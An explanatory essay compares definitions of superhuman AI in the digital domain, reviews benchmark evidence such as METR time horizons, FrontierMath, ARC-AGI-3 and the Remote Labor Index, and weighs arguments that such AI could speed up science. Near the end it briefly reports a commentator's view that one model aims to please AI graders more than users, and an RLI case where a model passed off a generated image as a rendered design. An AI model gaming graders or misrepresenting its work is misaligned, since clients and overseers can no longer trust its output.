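# Superhuman AI in the Digital Domain and the Prospect of Rapid Scientific Breakthroughs

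## What does it mean for an AI to be superhuman in the digital domain?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superhuman in the digital domain if it outperforms the best people at tasks that can be done through a computer, such as proving theorems, writing software, analysing data, drafting contracts or running a laboratory by email. This standard is broader than beating everybody at one narrow task, such as chess, which programs have done for decades, and narrower than doing every human job, including the physical ones, which no machine can do. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses nearly the same standard in her forecasts. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, she means systems that outperform the best human experts at any task that someone could do remotely from a computer, and she treats the automation of physical work as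 a separate, later step.

Much of the interest in the milestone comes from what it could do for science. Scientists spend a lot of their time reading, reasoning, calculating and writing, and a system that did all of this better than any of them might produce in a few years what would otherwise take decades. But scientists also have to wait for cells, patients, telescopes and factories, so it might not. Whether progress would be that fast depends partly on facts about laboratories and partly on what "superhuman" means, and people use the word in quite different ways.

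The question has become pressing mostly because of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and code and, increasingly, to take actions on a computer. Several companies that build them say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Systems well beyond that level are usually called artificial superintelligence (ASI).

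### Doing the work and checking the result

The digital domain includes all work whose inputs and actions pass through a computer. This work can have physical effects, because a computer can carry instructions to people and machines. A chemist who runs her laboratory from a hotel room, for example, is working in the digital domain. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what advanced AI might achieve, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a system that has no body but has every interface available to a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet). Through these it can order materials, give people directions, operate robots and direct experiments.

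Being able to do a task through a computer doesn't mean that a computer can check the result. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows from the axioms, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture. A chemist working from a hotel can pick a target molecule, order the reagents, send a protocol to a technician or a robot, and read the instrument files. But to learn whether the reaction produces the molecule, she has to wait for the technician or robot to run it and for the reaction to finish.

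If a superhuman AI took her place, every action may get faster or better, but the check would stay the same. Amodei makes much the same point in listing what would still limit such a system. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed. In particle physics, ingenious theorists have produced many different theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent theorists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

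Research forms a fully digital loop when a computer can propose an idea, try it out and check it decisively. Pure mathematics qualifies, and so does much of algorithm design, the search for faster ways to compute something, where a proof or a timing test settles most questions. Other digital checks are less decisive. A program that passes its automatic tests returns the right values on the inputs the engineers thought to try, but people may still not want the product. Similarly, a simulation of a molecule may give an answer that is wrong about the real molecule.

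### Ways of being better

An AI system can surpass people by doing better work, working faster, running as many copies at once, costing less, handling a wider range of tasks, or being more reliable. In most disputes about whether a system is superhuman, the two sides are judging it by different criteria from this list.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which are summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. The definition in Pablo and Leo's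 encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence* also requires it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

Bostrom's forms of superintelligence differ in what he called direct reach, the tasks each one is good at straight away. Their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could in time build the others. The pace of research depends at first on direct reach, where the difference between speed and numbers is large. In the reading-group guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Pollock describes the same limit in his notes on *Superintelligence*, where he says that a speed or quality superintelligence might solve some problems that a collective one could not, because those problems can't be split into parts.

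Amodei's figures illustrate the difference between throughput, the number of results in a given time, and latency, the time one project takes from start to finish. He supposes millions of copies of an AI, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year. But a problem that needs ten years of human thought in strict sequence, with each step depending on the last, would still take them a year. More copies would raise throughput, but only faster copies would reduce the latency of such a problem.

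A trained AI can also be copied, whereas a second surgeon takes as long to train as the first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, points out that an operator can duplicate a digital system together with its memory, so that all instances share what one has learned, and can halt or restart copies as demand changes. The paper also lists working memory and the speed of reading and writing as advantages, and all of these advantages grow as computers improve.

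Cost should be listed separately because a system can do better work than any expert and still be too expensive to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. Extrapolating from a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. However, they note that more capable systems may need much more computing.

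Breadth is the contested part of the definition. AI systems already have a kind of expertise in more subjects than any person could study, yet they fail at things most people find easy. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans are truly general and considers generality a flawed concept for describing where AI is going. This objection has some force for science, where a specialised system could matter a great deal, but it does little to help someone who wants to know whether a single system can run a whole research project.

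Average scores make it easy to overlook reliability. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on whether some check catches the errors.

### Whom does it have to beat?

A claim that an AI is "better than humans" needs to specify which humans. The best-known attempt to be precise is the scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), which ranks systems by performance and generality. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with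 that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow form, for a clearly scoped task, and a general form, for a wide range of non-physical tasks. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as Superhuman Narrow AI. The general form of the top level is called artificial superintelligence (ASI).

A general rating on this scale describes the minimum performance over *most* tasks, so a system can have a high rating despite serious weaknesses in some areas. The scale measures the quality of a system's work relative to people's, with no separate credit for speed or the number of copies running.

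Other definitions use experts as the standard. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, settles on AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as top expert-level performance in essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that no human meets this standard. The point applies to expert-level definitions generally, because even the best number theorist is usually a mediocre lawyer. A system that matches the top expert in every field at once is therefore more like a large collection of experts than like any one of them.

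Amodei's "powerful AI" also belongs in this group. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, uses all those remote interfaces more skillfully than the most capable people, and works alone on a task for days or weeks. He calls the millions of copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which compares AI to something closer to an institution than an individual.

Outperforming an institution is harder than outperforming its best member. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects evidence that individuals often lose to groups of similar average intelligence in head-to-head cognitive competition. Genewein and colleagues therefore require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do the same work perhaps ten times faster. With 20,000 experts,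 that would be 200,000 expert-years of work in about one year. The group is hypothetical and coordinates as well as people possibly could, so outperforming a slow bureaucracy would not be enough. The system must also outperform the group on virtually all tasks, which excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

The experts in this definition may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve, and the standard for "better than people" would otherwise keep rising. Without the fixed date and the ten-year limit, the group could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem, so no system could ever beat them.

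### Tests by replacement

Another approach looks at what happens when AI takes over from people, without ranking. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines a sequence of milestones this way, starting with the work of AI companies.

An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI. To qualify, it must let the project move as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of the project's computing power. A superhuman AI researcher can do this and also matches the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is more capable still, at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United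 States after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources.

To qualify as ASI, the top level, a system must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. If *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median professional, then *s*(ASI) − *s*(best) = 2 × *s*(best), so an ASI stands three times as far above the median as the best human does. No real population contains anyone that good, so the forecasters obtain *s* by imagining unlimited draws from the human population. The definition is precise, but nobody could directly measure whether a system meets it.

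In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a test that needs no ranking. She defines three milestones by how much a sector's output would fall without humans. In farming, it would still fall by 100%, because tractors do not harvest crops on their own. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the humans. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise without the humans. This has already happened in chess, where a human partner adds expense to a strong program without improving its play.

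The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery and by 100% without people. A figure such as "AI writes 80% of the code" therefore cannot establish adequacy, let alone parity.

Genewein and colleagues mention a definition close to supremacy, under which a system counts as ASI when adding a large group of humans barely changes its performance. They set this definition aside, partly because it may be a much higher bar, since people who can use a superintelligence may keep contributing something for a long time.

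### One imagined system, many verdicts

Is an AI system superhuman if it proves theorems better than any mathematician and writes software fifty times faster than a good engineer, at the same quality, but chooses experiments worse than a competent head of laboratory? When asked which of thirty compounds to make next, such a system tends to pick ones from which nobody learns anything.

| Definition | What the system must beat | Verdict |
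|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's speed superintelligence | A human mind, by doing the same things much faster | Met for software, not in general |
| Bostrom's quality superintelligence | Any person, on tasks out of human reach | Met in mathematics, if its proofs are out of human reach |
| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | Any current cognitive system, across many general domains | Doubtful: every copy has the same weakness |
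| Superhuman Narrow AI (Morris and colleagues) | Everyone, at one scoped task | Met for theorem proving |
| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | Everyone, at most non-physical tasks | Open: three skills cannot settle it |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Nobel winners in most fields, and the most capable people at remote work | Failed on directing experiments |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | An AI project's whole coding staff | Probably met |
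| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | The top researcher's judgement about AI experiments | Failed, if the weakness extends to AI experiments |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unclear |
| Cotra's three milestones | A sector's output without its people | Varies by sector |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, at virtually all tasks | Failed |

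Some of these verdicts are less certain than they look in a table. The TED-AI row is unclear because a system could pass the test without fitting the description. Scientists who choose experiments hold a small share of remote jobs, so a system could in principle automate 95% of remote jobs and still be poor at choosing experiments, the skill an experimental science most needs. But product managers and investors also decide what is worth trying, so the same weakness might well show up in their jobs too.

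Cotra's milestones give the strangest results. In software, the system is plausibly past adequacy. In chemistry, it may not reach adequacy at all, mainly because most laboratories would have nobody to load the instruments without people. Its poor judgement is a lesser reason. With a fully robotic laboratory, it would waste a lot of reagents but make some progress, which would be enough for adequacy but nowhere near enough for parity.

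Whether an AI counts as superhuman also depends heavily on whom it is compared with. The imagined system picks experiments badly compared with a laboratory head, but the median adult, given the same thirty compounds, would probably do worse. The flaw hardly counts by the lower standard that Genewein and colleagues use for AGI, which is median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

### Is superintelligence already here?

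The economist Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion, that AI is already superhuman. Computers had superhuman memory and calculating speed long before language models. In the 1970s mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem (that four colours suffice for any flat map) by reducing it to a very large number of cases and having a computer check them, a job no human could do. But computers lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognise loose patterns. Smith argues that language models supplied these at roughly human level, and that the combination can do things no human can, such as reading an entire scientific literature in minutes and extracting many of its main conclusions.

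He grants that the resulting abilities are uneven but does not think this matters, because humans took over the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart.

A Noahpinion reader asked a scientist who had spent months on a project with an AI why the scientist would be working at all if the AI were superintelligent. The reader added that people still decide what they are trying to do and why. This objection is an informal version of Cotra's test, and Smith's claim looks weak by that test because a research group without its human members would not produce much. The claim looks strong by Bostrom's idea of speed, applied to reading and calculating. It fails the standard of Genewein and colleagues, which requires superiority on virtually all tasks, because Smith himself says humans are still better at some.

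So the disagreement is largely about which definition to use, and the jaggedness, or unevenness, of AI abilities makes it worse. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, observes that it can leave big gaps between the dates when different definitions of AGI are met. Serious people have announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others think it is a decade or more away.

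Smith also speculates that AI may never be much better than people at taste, judgement and intuition, because people may already be near the limit of what can be learned from sparse data. If he is right, the imagined system that judges experiments poorly could improve until it matched a good laboratory head and then stop, even as its speed and memory kept growing. How much that would hold science back depends on which parts of the work require judgement.

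### The cycle of research

Research roughly follows a cycle of question, hypothesis, test, analysis, verification and use. A group that wants a new antibiotic, for example, asks which weakness in a bacterium is worth attacking and guesses that a certain kind of molecule will block a certain enzyme. It makes some of these molecules, tests them on bacterial cultures, and analyses the growth curves to decide whether the effect is real or noise. Usually the group has to go back and make a new guess, many times over. When a molecule does seem to work, other laboratories try to verify the result by repeating it. The drug can be used only after trials in patients and once a factory can make it.

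A system in the digital domain can take part in all of these steps, but it can settle by itself only those that a computer can check. Research taste, as AI Futures Project defines it, is used in choosing the question, choosing what to test, and analyzing the results, when someone has to decide what the last result means for what to do next.

A hypothetical example shows how weak taste slows research. Suppose each test takes two weeks and the group runs them one after another. If one proposal in five works, the group waits ten weeks on average for a success. If one in twenty works, it waits forty weeks. Analysing the data fifty times faster wouldn't change either figure much. With enough money and bench space, the group could run twenty tests at once and avoid much of the delay.

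In mathematics the same weakness would do much less harm. A bad idea for a proof wastes some computing time, but the checker rejects any step that does not follow, and the system tries another idea. The choice of question still matters, because Lean will accept a correct proof even if the theorem is of no use to mathematicians.

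## How close are today's systems to that standard?

As of late 2026, the best AI systems get almost every question right on one of the hardest mathematics tests available, but they complete only about one in six freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. Both kinds of work are done on a computer, so whether a system looks superhuman in the digital domain depends a lot on which tasks it is tested on. AI systems have done much better on tests that a computer can mark than on tests that need a human judge.

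### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to tell what a system could do in practice from an ordinary benchmark score.

METR describes the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Then an AI agent (a model plus software that lets it use tools) attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

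*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on *b*, and it is larger when success falls more slowly.

For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon was only about 4 hours, according to Naam's sceptical November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A fourfold gap means that *b* is 1, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. On the same curve, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks,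 and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curve falls slowly because the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the length of time an AI can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project. Somebody who already knew the code would often need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

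Horizons have grown very fast, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it doesn't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could tell that its horizon was long but couldn't measure it precisely. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates of shorter horizons are more stable. When METR enlarged the set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

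Even a precise time horizon would be an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

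In November 2026, METR partly addressed the lack of difficult tasks with a new round of measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the results on judgement were poor. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

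### Two tests that went from near zero to near perfect

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians wrote its problems at the level of their own research, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

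The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026. Faulty problems may have lowered some early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%. The test still requires much less than mathematical research does, because the solver receives a finished question with a known answer and doesn't have to choose a problem or prove something new about it.

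ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the environments. The best AI score was 0.5% at launch in March 2026. In July it was 30.16%, by Claude Opus 5, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

The same model also scored 99.9% on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports both scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The lower score used a standard harness that treats every company's model alike. The higher one used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model at any moment. This matters in long games because a model that loses track of what it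 has learned will repeat its mistakes.

Changing the harness raised the score by 37 percentage points, more than the 33-point gap between Astra and July's leader. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models. The 99.9% score is more relevant to what a complete system can do, but it is likely to depend on how well the software suits the task.

### Long projects with a client at the end

Researchers spend most of their working day on longer jobs that run across several programs, rather than on problems with known answers. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is meant to capture this kind of work with 108 professional workflows on a desktop computer. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours. To complete the final product, an agent has to carry information between applications, old records and files that may change as it works.

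*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines two scores for the benchmark. Partial accuracy is the average share of each task that the agent completed, and binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which it got everything right. If every task had ten requirements and an agent always met nine, its partial accuracy would be 90% and its binary accuracy zero. Binary accuracy is the better guide to whether someone could hand over the job without redoing it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists where agents go wrong on these workflows: keeping track of constraints, remembering intermediate information, noticing hidden changes and verifying the result.

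The newest product claims often use more lenient scoring. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on a partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On a stricter test of financial analysis, which required a correct answer on all five independent attempts, OpenAI reported 62.5%.

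The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI systems can produce finished work, using real freelance commissions in areas such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good by the standard of a paying client.

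When the index launched, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

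Many of the failures look fine at first. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was malformed.

An automated judge missed much of this. The Center for AI Safety calibrated the judge on older models, then tested it on newer ones. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the scores from human evaluators, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the bathroom fake, the judge would have had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, and agents are weak at that kind of computer use.

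RLI may also understate the remaining gap. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that its tasks are so well-defined and self-contained that even a high score would not imply the automation of whole professions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test closer to a job, in which six models were given real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

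### Why performance is so uneven

Much of the pattern depends on whether a computer can check the work. Developers improve recent models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can grade an enormous number of attempts, but less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work without easy checks may not have sped up as much.

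A check also helps while the system is working. Suppose an agent solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect check it can try ten times and keep whatever passes, which raises its chance of success to 89%. Without one, it has ten candidate answers and no good way to choose between them.

Checks also make big jobs easier to divide. Rewriting a program in another language might take a person months, but if the program comes with thousands of tests, each failing test is a small job. A large team of programmers who hardly knew the project could finish it this way, and so can many copies of an AI. They would probably make mistakes in code the tests didn't cover, and the result might be hard to maintain. The bathroom project is harder to divide because the floor plan, the 3D model and the images have to match, and the client has to like the room.

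This may be why human working time predicts success on RLI so poorly. The success rate does not fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a curve like METR's does not fit. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

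The same property affects what researchers measure. Automatic scoring is easy, so benchmarks tend to use tasks that AI companies can also train on. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried work. METR saw the effect directly when agents performed substantially worse under holistic scoring than under algorithmic scoring.

Better training on checkable tasks may even make models behave worse in some ways. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's reading of early user reports, but it is consistent with the RLI results.

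### Are the weak areas catching up?

There is good reason to doubt that this unevenness is permanent, since the weak areas have also been improving. The best RLI score rose more than sixfold in less than a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of programming.

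*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for sudden jumps in AI performance confined to narrow groups of tasks. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 job tasks, and the study mostly found gradual improvement across tasks. However, it included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly address, which leaves out a lot of what makes RLI hard.

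METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar evidence in areas such as computer use and self-driving. Time horizons grew roughly exponentially in these areas too, but from very different starting points. If two areas improve at the same rate, a hundredfold gap between them is a delay of fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling and nearly four years at seven months.

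Naam disputes that the rates are the same. He uses company data on real internal tasks to estimate the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 to 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. That would mean the gap is widening, but a few months of data from one company can't settle the question.

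Some of the RLI increase came from the setup, as with ARC-AGI-3. The Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with better software, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work, and gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. I don't expect the setup to explain the whole increase, since Fable 5 also did far better than Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup.

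### Which definitions do current systems meet?

GPT-6 Astra probably meets the Superhuman Narrow standard of Morris and colleagues on research-level mathematics questions with checkable answers, because the problems cover too many specialised fields for any one mathematician to be likely to match its score. ARC-AGI-3 can't support a similar claim because people solve every environment, so a near-perfect score shows only that the AI has matched them. When agents succeed at well-specified software tasks, they have something like Bostrom's speed superintelligence, but they are still too unreliable on long tasks to have it for software engineering as a whole.

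Today's systems may already meet the lowest general standard, the median human performance that Genewein and colleagues require for AGI. Failing to design an engagement ring in 3D software doesn't rule this out, because the median adult couldn't do it either. Morris and colleagues instead compare systems with skilled people. Fable 5 fell short of the hired professional on about five RLI projects in six, which counts against even their "Competent" level. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because freelance design and media work is only part of the digital domain.

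A 25% success rate on part of OpenAI's programming suggests that today's systems fall well short of AI Futures Project's automated coder, which could replace the whole coding staff. TED-AI is further away. No benchmark gives a system the three months of preparation that the TED-AI test allows, but that preparation would have to improve performance enormously for a current system to pass. METR's results on judgement suggest that current models can't direct experiments as well as Amodei's powerful AI would. The ASI of Genewein and colleagues is the furthest off, since it would have to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, and present systems still usually do worse than one freelancer.

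## Why might such an AI make science much faster?

Amodei makes the best-known case for much faster science. It concerns "powerful AI", which nobody has built yet. He predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine will make the progress that human scientists alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" and expects the same speedup in neuroscience.

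He thinks that by the end of that period, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years, partly because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. That comparison is weak because, as he acknowledges, much of the earlier rise came from preventing deaths in childhood. He says he used no rigorous method for these predictions and that their details will almost certainly be wrong.

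Amodei bases the tenfold speed-up on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. His examples include the gene-editing tool CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long series of experiments. Many began as cheap projects that few colleagues believed in. Most don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

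Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would be a speed-up of about a hundredfold or more. He doubts that anyone could fit the work into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a certain time. But over several years, a very large number of projects could run side by side.

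### Where the speed would come from

The simplest mechanisms are the number of copies and their speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do about as much thinking as the world's roughly ten million working researchers. Amodei bases his range of 10 to 100 times human speed on existing models, which can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20.

A trained AI also skips the decades of education that a scientist needs. This advantage grows as a field grows, because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine an AI that spends the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics that is only five years old.

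Improving how well the AI thinks could matter more than running more copies of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although human brains vary only modestly in size. They also cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, beat "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted.

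No person can read the whole scientific literature, so researchers in one field can miss useful facts already known in another. Amodei's example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists have known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. An AI that knew both bacterial immunity and gene editing might have made the connection sooner. It probably couldn't have saved all 25 years, though, because biologists needed some of that time for laboratory experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria and how it works.

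*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will search far more hypotheses than people can. In cosmology or genetics, the number of possible models is enormous, and scientists use intuition to pick a few to examine. Some of the group built Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents. They asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect known as a ghost, and it did so on its own.

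Lastly, such an AI could choose better experiments. If a laboratory can run only a hundred experiments a year, doubling its success rate doubles the number of successes without new equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when thinking is abundant and experiments are scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. The AI could also reanalyse existing data.

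These last few mechanisms require good judgement, which is where current systems are weakest. Jimenez and colleagues think people will still frame the important questions and recognise which results matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason in principle why AI could not overtake the best humans at insight and creativity too. If Jimenez and colleagues are right, the speed-up would be smaller, because people would still have to choose the questions at human speed.

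### How effort turns into discoveries

Economists describe the link between research effort and progress with an idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this one:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is total research effort, and *α* is a constant that sets the scale. They measure *A* by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

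The exponent *λ* (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work when more of them work in parallel, which economists call "stepping on toes". With *λ* at 0.75, a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast. The exponent *β* (beta) reflects how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones run out, which economists call "fishing out". With *β* at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth rate to less than a fifth of what it was, unless effort rises.

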